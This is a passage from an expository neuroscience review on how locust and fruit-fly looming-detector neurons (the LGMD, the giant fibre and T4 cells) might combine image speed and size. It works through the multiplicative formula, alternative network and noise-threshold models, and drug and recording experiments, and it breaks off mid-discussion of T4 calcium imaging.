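A product peaks at the same moment as its logarithm, which here is log θ′ − αθ. As the object approaches, log θ′ grows at a rate of 2τ/(τ² + (l/|v|)²), while αθ grows at a rate of 2α(l/|v|)/(τ² + (l/|v|)²). The denominators are the same. While τ is large, the speed term grows faster and the product rises. The two rates are equal when

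τ = α × l/|v|

and from then on the size term grows faster and the product falls. This is the straight line in the recordings, apart from the delay.

For one neuron, Gabbiani and colleagues measured an α of 4.7 and a delay of 27 ms. If l/|v| is 30 ms, the product peaks 4.7 × 30 = 141 ms before collision, when the image is 2 arctan(1/4.7) ≈ 24 degrees across. Firing peaks 27 ms later, 114 ms before collision. The table gives the formula's values during this approach.

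| Time to collision (ms) | Image size (degrees) | Angular speed (degrees per second) | exp(−αθ) | Product (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.6 | 21 | 0.495 | 46 |
| 200 | 17.1 | 84 | 0.247 | 90 |
| 141 | 24.0 | 165 | 0.139 | 100 |
| 100 | 33.4 | 315 | 0.065 | 88 |
| 50 | 61.9 | 1,011 | 0.006 | 27 |

Between 200 and 100 ms before collision, the speed rises by a factor of almost four and the exponential falls by about the same factor, so the product barely changes. For the fastest approaches, with l/|v| at 5 ms, the same α and delay put the firing peak 3.5 ms after collision. The recorded peaks also shifted to the moment of collision or later when l/|v| was small.

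### Which sums the recordings exclude

In their 2004 review, Gabbiani and colleagues report that two additive formulas could not reproduce the recordings: speed minus size (θ′ − αθ) and speed minus an exponential of size (θ′ − exp(αθ)). The geometry explains why each fails.

For θ′ − αθ, a peak requires the two terms to grow equally fast, which happens when

2τ / (τ² + (l/|v|)²) = α

Here α is a rate, because it converts an angle into a speed. If this equation has two solutions for τ, their product is (l/|v|)², so the formula has a trough at a τ larger than l/|v| and a peak at a τ smaller than l/|v|. The peak therefore comes when the image is more than 90 degrees wide. The neurons peaked after the image reached 15 to 40 degrees, and the squares in the 1999 experiment stopped growing at 80 degrees.

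The formula θ′ − exp(αθ) can peak at a realistic size, but that size changes with l/|v|. Suppose α is again 4.7 per radian, and the exponential term is weighted so that the formula peaks at 24 degrees when l/|v| is 30 ms. It then peaks at 44 degrees when l/|v| is 10 ms and at 15 degrees when l/|v| is 40 ms. A larger α narrows this spread but can't remove it.

Ruling out these two formulas does not rule out sums in general. The standard model of the giant fibre, an escape neuron in the fruit fly, is a weighted sum of four inputs. One input tracks the image's speed, another grows more inhibitory as the image gets larger, and two respond most at particular sizes. Gabbiani, Preuss and Dewell (2023), in *Approaching object acceleration differentially affects the predictions of neuronal collision avoidance models*, found that this model's response to an approaching object resembles the locust formula's.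 The expression log θ′ − αθ is also a sum, and it peaks at the same time as the product because it is the product's logarithm. Both rejected formulas used θ′ rather than log θ′.

The product by itself fits the firing rate only for l/|v| between 5 and 25 ms. To cover the whole range up to 50 ms, Gabbiani and colleagues had to raise it to a power, with one exponent while the firing rate rises and another while it falls.

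In their 1999 paper, Gabbiani and colleagues plotted the firing rate at each moment against the value of the product. The curve was steeper for slow approaches than for fast ones. When l/|v| was 20 ms or less, the same value of the product also went with more firing after the peak than before it. A fixed function converting the product into firing rate would have given one curve for all approaches, both before and after the peak, so Gabbiani and colleagues fitted a separate S-shaped curve for each value of l/|v| and each phase of the response. This worked well in 13 of the 15 neurons, although for l/|v| of 5 and 10 ms the curves did not fit throughout the response in any neuron.

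They attributed the discrepancies to ion channels in the LGMD and to the time its membrane takes to charge. That is plausible, but with so many adjustable curves, the shape of the response is weak evidence for a product. The case for a product therefore depends mostly on the timing of the peak. In *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties*, Keil (2015) pointed out that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the extra function in the neuron's biophysics.

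### What the timing of the peak can prove

Gabbiani and colleagues also worked out which formulas are consistent with the timing. They assumed that the firing rate depends only on the image's speed and on αθ, both at a time δ earlier, and that the function is the same for every animal except for the values of α and δ.

At the required peak, log θ′ and αθ are growing equally fast, yet the firing rate is momentarily steady. Raising log θ′ and αθ by the same small amount must therefore leave the firing rate unchanged. If this is true for every combination of speed and size, the firing rate can depend only on the difference log θ′ − αθ. It must then have the form

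firing rate = g(θ′ × exp(−αθ))

where g is some increasing function. The timing says nothing more about g, because stretching a curve vertically doesn't move its peak.

If g leaves its input unchanged, the firing rate is the product. If g is a logarithm, the firing rate is log θ′ − αθ, plus a constant because a firing rate can't be negative. This is the general rescaling argument applied to one neuron, and Gabbiani and colleagues used it when they suggested that the LGMD might multiply by adding logarithms. The timing of the peak is therefore good evidence against θ′ − αθ, but it doesn't favour the product over log θ′ − αθ.

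The proof also needs the condition to hold for every combination of speed and size, and the recordings test far fewer. At the threshold size, αθ is always just under 2. It is 1.93 in an animal with an α of 3 and 1.99 in one with an α of 7.5, which is about the range that Gabbiani and colleagues measured. Other kinds of formula can therefore get the timing right too. One is

θ × exp(−θ/θ₀)

which depends on size alone and peaks when θ equals θ₀, however fast the object comes. Preuss and colleagues proposed a formula of this kind in 2006 for the Mauthner cell, a neuron that triggers the goldfish's startle response.

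In their 2023 paper, Gabbiani and colleagues showed that the locust and goldfish formulas can be converted into each other for any object approaching at constant speed, provided the conversion may differ with l/|v| and between the rise and the fall. The extra curves in the 1999 fits had the same freedom. The conversion is possible because size and speed are not independent in such an approach:

θ′ = 2 sin²(θ/2) / (l/|v|)

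so anyone who knows l/|v| and the image's size can work out its speed. The height of the peak does distinguish the formulas if neither has an extra curve. The product's peak is inversely proportional to l/|v|, while the goldfish formula's peak always has the same height. The LGMD fires faster for small or fast objects, which favours a formula that includes speed. A more direct test is to change how speed and size go together.

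### A network that needs no multiplying neuron

The product could describe the firing rate without the LGMD itself doing the multiplication. Bermúdez i Badia, Bernardet and Verschure (2010), in *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, argued that the multiplicative account does not explain the hardest part, which is how the locust's visual system picks out an object, measures its size and speed, and delivers the two measurements separately to the LGMD. They built a network in which no component measures size or speed.

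The model's eye is a camera image of 32 by 24 points. The first layer of model neurons sharpens edges, and the second contains some cells that respond when light appears at a point and others that respond when it disappears. Pairs of neighbouring cells of these two kinds detect an edge that moves from one to the other. Each unit in the next layer collects signals from motion detectors at a set distance around it, and becomes active only if enough of them detect outward motion at once. The units at the centre of an expanding square are therefore most active when its edges reach that distance. The LGMD adds up their signals, and inhibition from the second layer lowers its activity once the object has grown past the preferred size.

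In this network, the wiring sets the threshold size. When Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues changed the distance so that the preferred size was 25, 29 or 36 degrees, the slope of the line relating peak time to l/|v| changed accordingly, but the relationship stayed linear, with a correlation above 0.99.

The multiplicative formula fitted the network's firing rate with a correlation of 0.98, so a good fit to the formula can't show that a neuron multiplies. The figure doesn't measure how well the network matches a locust. The network also contains a curved conversion from the LGMD's voltage to its firing rate, modelled on recordings. In the multiplicative account, this conversion performs the exponentiation. Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues think its real purpose is to prevent false alarms by keeping the response to distant objects low. They ran the network on a fast robot, where 88 per cent of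 its collision warnings came at a suitable distance from the wall. This shows that the network can steer a robot, but it is weak evidence that locusts are wired in the same way.

The network did better on tests that changed the approaching object's appearance. The timing of its peak kept the same straight-line relation for a solid square, a solid circle, a checkerboard and a set of concentric squares. The relation also held when the object approached from the side, until its image began to leave the camera's view. The real LGMD is similarly tolerant. By contrast, Gabbiani and colleagues reported in 2004 that a simple simulation of the multiplicative account, which treated the LGMD as a single point that added its inputs, got the timing right for a solid square approaching head-on but not for textured objects or other directions. They concluded that the way the dendrites combine signals must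 matter, but one would also expect this failure if much of the computation happened before the signals reached the LGMD.

Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues gave a further reason to distrust the standard experiment. They took a weighted sum of the brightness of every point in the image and adjusted the weights to match their network's response to an approaching object. The sum reproduced the response, although it contains no multiplication, motion detectors or threshold. It failed only when they tested it with receding objects.

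### Objects that grow at a constant rate

Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues proposed distinguishing their network from the multiplicative formula with an object whose image grows by the same number of degrees every second. With θ′ constant, only the exponential can change, so the product is largest at the start and then decays. With an α of 4.7, it halves each time the image grows by about 8.5 degrees. The network's units still respond only once the edges reach a certain distance, so in simulations the network peaked at its preferred size as usual.

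Hatsopoulos and colleagues had shown locusts stimuli of this kind in 1995. According to Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues, the firing rose quickly, peaked and then declined more slowly. Both explanations fit this result. It might be the decay that the product predicts, with its start smoothed because a real neuron needs time to build up its response, or it might be a peak at a preferred size. Testing several growth rates would help distinguish them, because a neuron with a preferred size should peak at that size every time, while one that follows the product should peak soon after the image starts to grow.

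Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues also cited a 2008 study by Santer and colleagues of locusts preparing to jump. The locusts drew up their hind legs at a fixed delay after the image reached a certain size, whether it grew steadily or accelerated as it would in a real approach. This would fit a neuron with a preferred size. But the locusts still drew up their legs, with more variable timing, after the experimenters had cut the nerve cord that carries the DCMD's signals. The behaviour is therefore uncertain evidence of how the LGMD works.

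Dewell, Carroll-Mikhail and colleagues (2023) ran a more thorough test in *Convergent escape behaviour from distinct visual processing of impending collision*, recording from the same pathway in *Schistocerca americana*, a grasshopper closely related to locusts. They simulated objects that approached at constant speed, objects that sped up or slowed down as they approached, and images whose edges moved outwards at a constant speed between 34 and 131 degrees per second. They compared the multiplicative formula with the goldfish formula, which depends only on size.

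For constant-speed approaches, the two formulas predict the same peak times. The size-only formula always peaks at the same image size. The product peaks at a slightly larger size if the object accelerates, because the speed term keeps growing quickly for longer, and at a smaller size if the object slows down. If the image grows at a constant rate, the product peaks at a much smaller size.

Dewell and colleagues found that the product described the grasshopper's neural responses best, but the animals' escape behaviour followed a fixed image size whether or not the object accelerated. They suggest that circuits closer to the muscles process the signal again. That would also explain how the leg movements in the 2008 study could follow image size even if the LGMD does not.

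These results also count against the 2010 network, because it predicts a peak at the preferred size when the image grows steadily. They don't count against every such network, since the experiment compared two formulas, and a network with different delays or connections might follow the product more closely. More recent recordings don't add much on this question. Santa Rita, Zhang and Gray (2025), in *Responses of a locust visual interneuron*, tested 33 trajectories, including some in which the object changed course, but always used a sphere of the same size moving at the same speed.

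No stimulus of this kind can distinguish the product from log θ′ − αθ, because a suitable output curve converts either into the other. Choosing between them requires measuring the signals that enter the LGMD and the voltage they produce there.

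## Recording, drugs and silencing: where the multiplication happens

The LGMD is large enough for researchers to put a fine glass electrode inside its dendrites or its output fibre, the axon, close to the *spike initiation zone* where spikes begin. Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2002), in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming*, made such recordings in 91 locusts. They wanted to know whether the signals for speed and size first meet on the LGMD or before it, and whether the cell converts voltage into firing rate exponentially, as it must if it multiplies by adding logarithms.

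### Inhibition before the neuron or on it

The LGMD's dendrites form three fields. The largest is fan-shaped and receives excitation from fibres that preserve the layout of the eye, so neighbouring points in the scene excite neighbouring branches. The two smaller fields receive inhibition that depends on the size of the image. In their 2004 review, Gabbiani and colleagues report that cutting the bundle of about 500 fibres that leads to one of these fields removed the inhibition caused by darkening but not that caused by brightening. Inhibition that reaches the LGMD through these fields is called *feedforward*. The circuit also has *lateral* inhibition, in which active excitatory fibres weaken their neighbours' signals before those signals reach the LGMD.

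Claire Rind, who studied the same neuron, argued in 1996 that lateral inhibition competes with excitation while an object approaches, and that feedforward inhibition acts only after the object stops moving. In simulations, Rind and D. I. Bramwell showed that lateral inhibition with suitable timing could be important in controlling the excitation. Other evidence also suggested that lateral inhibition mattered. It was known to reduce the LGMD's response to objects that move across the field of view, and in 1998 Rind and Simmons reported that the excitatory fibres form synapses with one another, which could be where the lateral inhibition occurs. If Rind was right, excitation and inhibition interact mostly before the signals reach the LGMD, which leaves little for the cell itself to multiply.

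Gabbiani and colleagues doubted that results from objects moving sideways would apply to approaching ones. Lateral inhibition takes time to spread from one fibre to the next, so the edges of a fast-growing image should move faster than the inhibition spreads. To test this, they looked for background patterns that would activate one kind of inhibition at a time.

Eight locusts viewed an approaching square over faint grey and white stripes that drifted slowly outwards. On their own, the stripes produced only a spike or two and caused no inhibitory voltage changes in the LGMD, so they must have acted mainly through lateral inhibition. They reduced the neuron's firing only in the early part of the approach. Once the square was wider than about 24 degrees, the response was almost the same with or without the stripes. With the stripes, the peak came slightly later, but its height and the number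 of spikes around it did not change significantly.

By contrast, a fast version of the pattern produced strong inhibitory voltage changes inside the LGMD. It appeared 200 ms before the end of the approach and lasted 50 ms. The neuron stopped firing about 40 ms after the pattern appeared, even when it had been firing vigorously. In 70 per cent of approaches across ten animals, the onset of the pattern determined when the firing peaked.

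These experiments show that feedforward inhibition can stop the neuron firing late in an approach and that extra lateral inhibition can't. They are weaker evidence about the lateral inhibition that the object itself causes, because the square's own edges may already have driven that inhibition to its limit, in which case the stripes could not have increased it. Blocking lateral inhibition would be a better test, and the 2004 review suggested doing so with drugs.

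Gabbiani and colleagues blocked feedforward inhibition in ten LGMDs by injecting picrotoxin next to each neuron's two inhibitory fields. Picrotoxin blocks the chloride channels that this inhibition opens. The responses to an approaching square became stronger, lasted longer and peaked later, and the peak firing rate rose to an average of 191 per cent of its normal value. The fast pattern, which had silenced the neuron, now excited it, so it must normally cause both excitation and inhibition, with the inhibition quickly overriding the excitation.

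On average, the drug began to have an effect when the square was about 23 degrees wide, close to the size at which the slow stripes stopped having one. Gabbiani and colleagues concluded that feedforward inhibition takes over just as lateral inhibition fades. But individual values varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 degrees for the drug and 12 for the stripes, so the timing may be much less exact in any one animal.

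The conclusion also depends on the assumption that picrotoxin doesn't affect lateral inhibition. Gabbiani and colleagues made this assumption because Rind and Simmons had suggested that lateral inhibition works through a kind of receptor that picrotoxin doesn't block. That suggestion was based on anatomy, and the 2004 review still described it as a hypothesis.

The picrotoxin result is good evidence that speed-dependent excitation and size-dependent inhibition meet on the LGMD. It doesn't show that they multiply there, because removing inhibition would also strengthen the response if the cell subtracted inhibition from excitation. The same would happen in a network like the one Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues built, in which inhibition also reaches the LGMD. The size of the effect doesn't match the simplest version of the formula. With an α of 4.7, the size factor is 0.139 when the image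 is 24 degrees wide, so removing it completely should multiply the firing rate by about seven, but the measured peak didn't quite double. The drug may have blocked only part of the inhibition, or the neuron may have been close to its maximum firing rate.

### From voltage to spikes

Gabbiani and colleagues next examined the spike initiation zone. They injected tetrodotoxin, which blocks the sodium channels that produce spikes, into the axon close to their electrode. This removed the spikes and revealed the underlying voltage, which reached the same peak as before but rose an average of 180 ms later in seven animals. The sodium channels therefore speed up the neuron's response as well as producing its spikes. The proposed algorithm has no step for this, although the shift is a large part of the duration of a typical approach.

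To study how voltage is converted into firing rate, they recorded without drugs near the same place and filtered out the spikes. They then compared the remaining voltage with the firing rate in successive 5 ms windows and tried fitting a straight line, a power of the voltage, and an exponential.

| Best description of firing rate | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Third power of voltage | 7 |
| Sixth power of voltage | 1 |
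| Third power or exponential, equally good | 1 |
| None of the curves | 1 |

A cube and an exponential can look very similar over the range of voltages a neuron uses. If the two curves agree at 8 and 16 mV above rest, then at 12 mV the cube gives 42 per cent of the firing rate at 16 mV and the exponential gives 35 per cent. The difference matters for multiplication because, on an exponential curve, lowering the voltage by a fixed amount always divides the firing rate by the same number, so a given amount of inhibition has the same proportional effect however strong the excitation is. On a cubic curve, dropping from 16 to 14 mV divides the rate by 1.5, while dropping from 10 to 8 mV divides it by almost 2.

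Gabbiani and colleagues suggested that the neuron may multiply only approximately, or that part of the exponentiation may happen before the signal reaches the spike initiation zone.

Their experiments also did not test the first half of the algorithm. They showed that speed excites the neuron and size inhibits it, but not that the voltage follows the logarithm of speed.

### A logarithm in a simulated dendrite

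Jones and Gabbiani took up that problem ten years later. They measured how the LGMD responds to a single facet of the eye and used a computer model to work out the combined effect of thousands of facets. The best experiment would be to record from the fibres that excite the LGMD while an object approaches, but they considered this beyond the techniques of the time.

They projected an image through a microscope onto one facet and darkened it at different rates, as if edges were crossing it at different speeds. They recorded the responses of light-sensitive cells, cells at the next stage, and the LGMD. In the LGMD, they measured the voltage, and also the current that flowed when they held the voltage fixed. From these recordings they could estimate how strongly a facet would excite the LGMD, and after what delay, for any speed of edge. They then simulated a square approaching an area of the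 eye with 2,674 facets, each connected to the model neuron by six synapses.

The total excitation in the simulation grew faster than the image's speed. Faster edges excite each facet more strongly, and as the square grows, its longer edges cross more facets at once. The excitatory conductance was roughly proportional to speed raised to the power of 1.48 for an approach with l/|v| at 10 ms, 1.70 at 40 ms and 2.13 at 80 ms.

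This might seem to rule out a logarithm, because the signal is being expanded and not compressed. But

log(θ′ⁿ) = n × log θ′

so if the dendrites take the logarithm of a power of speed, the result is still proportional to the logarithm of speed.

The model's dendrites did compress the signal, for the reason given by the steady-state voltage equation. As the voltage nears 0 mV, the *driving force* (the difference between the voltage and the reversal potential) shrinks, so each additional excitatory channel lets through less current. Jones and Gabbiani plotted the voltage near the spike initiation zone against the total excitatory conductance and fitted logarithmic curves, which accounted for 84 per cent of the variance for the fastest of the three approaches and 75 per cent for the other two.

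They checked the explanation in several ways. The dendritic voltage did approach 0 mV, and raising the reversal potential raised the speed at which the voltage levelled off. The dendritic voltage also had almost the same time course as the voltage near the spike initiation zone, so the compression must happen in the dendrites and not on the way to the axon. The compression persisted when they halved the model's membrane resistance, which changes how easily the voltage saturates.

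An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, and "logarithmic" is a loose description of a curve that flattens as it nears a ceiling. The weight on log speed (log θ′), calculated by multiplying each fitted slope by the corresponding power of speed, is almost 80 per cent larger in the slowest approach than in the fastest. If inhibition were fixed, the threshold size would therefore depend on how the object approached. In the model, the effect of inhibition was also larger in the slower approaches, which may be why the peak still came at nearly the same image size, about 24 degrees.

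All of this happened in a simulation. Nobody had recorded the compression directly in the LGMD's fine dendrites during an approach, and Jones and Gabbiani proposed that as a future experiment. The 2004 review describes indirect evidence from real locusts, in a test with up to six small black discs moving in different parts of the visual field. When several discs moved together, the neuron fired much less than the sum of its responses to each disc alone. The conversion from voltage to spikes can't easily explain this, because a cubic curve would exaggerate the combined response. Saturating dendrites should produce such a shortfall, but so would many other curves that level off.

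The model's dendrites were passive, but Jones and Gabbiani had unpublished evidence of one voltage-dependent channel and expected that it would, if anything, strengthen the compression. Dewell and Gabbiani (2019), in *Active membrane conductances and morphology of a collision detection neuron*, later reported that such channels and the cell's shape help the LGMD distinguish inputs that arrive together from inputs that don't. If so, the LGMD's response depends on more than the total excitatory conductance, and a curve relating that total to the voltage is incomplete.

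### Why size needs no logarithm

In Jones and Gabbiani's model, the inhibitory conductance that signalled size was proportional to the area the square stimulus covered, so it grew roughly as the square of the image's width. Its effect on the voltage followed an S-shaped curve. The size signal was therefore not logarithmic, although the proposal is often summarised as adding two logarithms.

The product's logarithm is log θ′ − αθ, so the cell only has to take the logarithm of speed. It can then subtract a signal proportional to the image's size.

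The formula requires the effect of inhibition to grow in proportion to image size, but in the model it did so only roughly. In an approach with l/|v| at 40 ms, the fitted curve rises by a factor of 2.8 as the image grows from 10 to 20 degrees and by a factor of 1.5 as it grows from 40 to 80, whereas a proportional effect would double each time.

The model is weaker evidence about inhibition for two other reasons. First, Jones and Gabbiani chose the strength of the inhibition so that the simulated neuron would peak at suitable times and fire at suitable rates. The neuron then peaked at a fixed image size, as a real LGMD does, which is reassuring but only partly a prediction. Second, they had little information about how the inhibitory cells respond to approaching objects, and said that their assumptions would need checking.

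The last step was too weak in the simulated neuron. Its firing rate grew as the voltage to the power 1.57, compared with the third power in most real LGMDs. Jones and Gabbiani argued that this wouldn't affect their conclusions about the dendrites, which seems right because the compression happens earlier. But the correct timing of the model's peak isn't evidence for exponentiation, because any increasing output curve would leave the peak at the same time.

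### Does cubing undo a logarithm?

Jones and Gabbiani treated the third-power curve as a good enough substitute for an exponential. Keil objected that it isn't. If the voltage represents log θ′ − αθ, an exponential recovers the product, but a cube gives

(log θ′ − αθ)³

which is a different function. He calculated what it would look like during an approach. It peaks at the same moment as the product, because cubing preserves order. But the peak is much flatter, so a small amount of noise can shift the apparent maximum a long way. When Keil added noise and located the maximum in 999 simulated trials, the timing errors exceeded 100 ms even at low noise levels. In real locusts, the time of the peak varies with a standard deviation of about 50 ms.

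Keil found that passing the cubed signal through an S-shaped curve restored a realistic response. The 1999 study had fitted this kind of curve between the product and the firing rate.

However, cubing flattens the peak only if the cubed quantity is negative. In Keil's calculation, log θ′ − αθ is negative throughout the approach and closest to zero at the peak. The cube of a negative number changes more slowly near zero, by 19 from −3 to −2 but by only 7 from −2 to −1. Keil adds a constant after cubing to make the result positive. But the cubic curve that Gabbiani and colleagues measured applies to the voltage above its resting level, which is positive during the response. If the constant is added before cubing, the peak becomes sharper, because the cube changes faster between 2 and 3 than between 1 and 2.

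With the right constant, the cube comes close to the exponential. For any x that isn't too large,

(1 + x/3)³ ≈ exp(x)

Let x be the logarithm of the product divided by its peak value, so x is 0 at the peak and negative elsewhere. For the approach with l/|v| = 30 ms and α = 4.7, the two sides compare as follows.

| Time to collision (ms) | Product, exp(x) (% of peak) | Cube, (1 + x/3)³ (% of peak) |
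|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46 | 41 |
| 200 | 90 | 90 |
| 141 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 88 | 88 |
| 50 | 27 | 18 |

For this to work, the voltage at the peak has to be about three times the change that one unit of x produces. If the ratio is different, the cube approximates the product raised to some power, which the fits to firing rates needed anyway. A cube can't undo a logarithm in general, as Keil says, but here it only has to do so over the range of voltages in one approach, where it may be adequate. That depends on how many millivolts correspond to each doubling of speed, which no one has measured in a living LGMD.

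### A model built on noisy thresholds

Keil also proposed his own model, which has no separate step for taking a logarithm or an exponential. It consists of the voltage equation with two inputs, an excitatory conductance proportional to the speed of the image and an inhibitory conductance that depends on the image's size. The inhibition is shunting, so it divides the effect of excitation.

Keil made an unusual assumption about how size becomes inhibition. In his model, the LGMD pools 500 inhibitory channels, each of which receives the size signal plus its own random noise and passes on only what exceeds a threshold. Without noise, no channel would respond until the image reached the threshold size, which is 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) with his standard settings. The noise pushes a few channels over the threshold early, and more as the image grows. The average inhibition equals the membrane's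 leak conductance when the image is about 23 degrees wide, and is about three times that at 29 degrees and fifty times at 52 degrees. Pooling many abrupt thresholds produces a smooth, steep curve, which near the threshold resembles a power of the image's size.

The model peaks before collision, and the time of its peak is nearly a linear function of l/|v|. Keil fitted it to 36 response curves from published studies, and both it and the multiplicative formula described them very well. For the 1995 recordings in which the image grew at a constant speed, the model's S-shaped curve followed the responses more closely than the formula's curve did. Keil describes these responses as decreasing while the image grew.

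The voltage in Keil's model also rises roughly with the logarithm of speed, because excitation saturates as it does in Jones and Gabbiani's simulation. Keil calls this a by-product. Finding the same relation in the neuron therefore does not prove that it multiplies by adding logarithms, since Keil's model produces the relation without the final exponential step.

Keil's model is weakest in how it converts voltage to firing rate. It treats any voltage above zero as the firing rate, which is a linear conversion, but Gabbiani and colleagues had found that a third power described most LGMDs better. The model could presumably use a cubic conversion, though its other settings might then have to change. No one had shown that the inhibitory inputs have the independent noise and thresholds the model requires, either.

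In Keil's model, the image size at which the neuron peaks depends on the amount of noise in the inhibitory channels, and noise in the excitatory channels hardly matters. He suggested a test based on this: if an experimenter could add noise to the inhibitory pathway before the thresholds, the preferred size should change. A more direct way to separate the two accounts would be to hold the image's size constant, vary its speed, and see whether a given amount of inhibition lowers the voltage by a fixed amount, as subtraction requires, or by a fixed proportion, as shunting does when excitation is weak.

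### The fly's giant fibre

The giant fibre, the fruit fly's escape neuron, does a similar job to the LGMD, and researchers can switch off particular types of cell that supply it. One spike in the giant fibre is enough to make a resting fly leap into the air, according to the review *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*. Two cell types, LC4 and LPLC2, together make 98.5 per cent of the synapses the giant fibre receives from the optic lobe, according to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging* (2025).

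von Reyn and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Integration Drives Probabilistic Behavior in the Drosophila Escape Response*, removed the input from LC4 cells while flies watched approaching objects. The part of the giant fibre's response that depended on the image's speed disappeared, and a part that depended on its size remained. They could predict the voltage with a sum of four terms, one for speed and three for size. Ache, Polsky and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Basis for Looming Size and Velocity Encoding*, then traced the missing size signal to LPLC2 cells. Silencing these cells removed the size component and left the speed component.

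These experiments are stronger than the locust studies in one respect, because the genetic methods remove one identified type of cell, whereas picrotoxin blocks every chloride channel it reaches. The result looks like the opposite of the one in the locust. Jang, Goodman and colleagues (2023) say in *Azimuthal invariance to looming stimuli in the Drosophila giant fiber escape circuit* that the two neurons use different algorithms to combine the features of an approaching object.

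But the fly researchers fitted their sum to the membrane potential, while the locust researchers fitted their product to the firing rate. If the LGMD multiplies by adding logarithms, its membrane potential is also a sum, log θ′ − αθ, and anyone who recorded only that voltage would conclude that the locust neuron adds. The fly's voltage also passes through a further step before it affects behaviour. The giant fibre usually triggers an escape with a single spike, so there is no firing rate to fit, but its voltage determines how likely that spike is. If the probability rises steeply with voltage, speed and size could multiply each other's effect on the chance of escape even though they add in the membrane.

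So part of the contrast comes from comparing different stages of the two neurons, but two differences would remain even if researchers recorded the same quantity in both.

One possible difference is how speed trades off against size. In the locust formula, doubling the speed makes up for about 8.5 degrees of growth in the image, from any starting speed. An increase from 100 to 200 degrees per second compensates for 8.5 degrees, but an increase from 500 to 600 compensates for only about 2. If speed enters the fly's sum in plain units, both increases have the same effect. This difference remains whatever the output curve. Experimenters can test for it by varying the speed and size of images independently and finding which combinations give the same response in each animal.

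The other difference is the effect of size alone. In the fly, size still excites the giant fibre after the speed signal has gone. In the locust, the known size signal is inhibitory, and when Gabbiani and colleagues applied tetrodotoxin to the excitatory fibres, the LGMD no longer depolarised. That experiment didn't remove the speed signal while sparing the size signal, so it isn't an exact counterpart of the fly experiments. Still, a product is zero when either factor is zero, so a neuron that responds to size without any speed signal isn't computing θ′ × exp(−αθ).

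How well a sum describes the giant fibre also depends on the stimulus. Jang and colleagues recorded its voltage in ten flies while objects approached one eye or both. The response to two objects at once, one on each side, was significantly smaller than the sum of the responses to each, and no larger than the response to one object alone. The researchers suggest that the neuron may quickly reach an upper limit. The locust neuron's response to two approaching objects is also smaller than the sum of its responses to each, although in those experiments both objects were in front of the same eye. A neuron can therefore add speed to size in one experiment but not add the two eyes' signals in another, which is a reason not to treat adding as a fixed property of the cell.

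A sum in the giant fibre does not make the whole circuit linear, because the LPLC2 cells that feed it combine their own inputs nonlinearly. Kohn, Heath and Behnia (2018) explain in *Eyes Matched to the Prize* that these cells respond strongly when edges move outwards from the centre of their field of view, and that inward motion inhibits them. LPLC2 cells may therefore do some of the computation in the fly that the LGMD does in the locust.

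Other neurons descending from the fly's brain may be a better match for the LGMD than the giant fibre is. *A Novel Neuronal Pathway for Visually Guided Escape in Drosophila melanogaster* (Fotowat, Fayyazuddin and colleagues, 2009) reports signals in these neurons that mark when the image reaches a threshold size, much as the LGMD's firing does. Removing their speed and size inputs one at a time would allow a closer comparison with the locust.

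## Voltage, conductance and gene knock-down in the fly's motion-detecting neurons

Part of the apparent difference between the locust's LGMD and the fly's giant fibre arose because researchers had fitted a firing rate in one and a voltage in the other. A similar problem affects work on the fly's T4 and T5 cells, the first neurons in its visual system that respond to the direction of motion. Some experiments, most of which measured calcium inside the cells, suggest that T4 and T5 amplify one signal by another, as multiplication would. Others, which measured voltage, suggest that the cells combine excitation and inhibition without amplification.

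### The inputs to a T4 cell

The fly's optic lobe consists of repeating columns, each of which handles light from one point in the scene. Neighbouring points are about 5 degrees apart. A T4 cell, which responds to brightening, has a dendrite spanning about seven columns, with at least three in a row along the cell's preferred direction. A bright edge moving in that direction enters the cell's *receptive field* (the part of the scene it responds to) on one side, crosses the centre and leaves on the other. Different cells give the dendrite its input at each of these places.

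| Input cell | Place in the receptive field | Transmitter | Effect on T4 | Active in | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi9 | Entry side | Glutamate | Inhibits | Darkness | Slow |
| Mi1 and Tm3 | Centre | Acetylcholine | Excites | Light | Fast |
| Mi4 | Exit side | GABA | Inhibits | Light | Slow |

Borst's model of amplification in the fly takes the positions from electron microscopy and the speeds from calcium imaging. Another GABA-releasing cell, C3, inhibits T4 on the exit side.

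Mi9, the unusual input, releases glutamate. Glutamate excites most neurons, but in insects it can also inhibit them by opening a chloride channel called GluClα. Fendl, Vieira and Borst (2020), in *Conditional protein tagging methods reveal highly specific subcellular distribution of ion channels*, attached a fluorescent tag to this channel to locate it in single cells. In T4, it was mostly at the far tips of the dendrite, where Mi9 makes its synapses. They counted an average of 20.5 clusters per dendrite, close to the 23 Mi9 synapses found by electron microscopy. T5 cells, which respond to darkening, had none on their dendrites.

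When a bright edge moves in the preferred direction, it first silences Mi9, which removes inhibition from the T4 cell. It then activates Mi1 and Tm3, which excite T4, and Mi4's slow inhibition arrives last. An edge moving the other way activates Mi4 first and silences Mi9 last, so both are inhibiting T4 when the excitation arrives. The wiring could therefore support both classic mechanisms, amplification (as in the correlator) and suppression (as in the veto model).

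### Amplification in calcium signals

To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers flash two neighbouring spots one after the other and compare the response with the sum of the responses to each spot alone. A response above the sum in the preferred direction is called amplification, and one below the sum in the opposite, or *null*, direction is called suppression. Half of a correlator should show only amplification, a veto detector only suppression, and a cell that just adds its inputs neither.

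Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, ran this test on T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They shone light out through the fly's eye from inside its head to see where each column pointed, then used a telescope to aim light pulses at single columns. To measure the responses, they imaged the ends of the T4 cells' axons, using a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises.

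Pairs of pulses along a row of four columns were tested in 15 cells from 11 flies. The lowest pair, on the entry side, produced only amplification, the middle pair produced both amplification and suppression, and the highest pair produced only suppression. Amplification was strongest when the second pulse began about half a second after the first.

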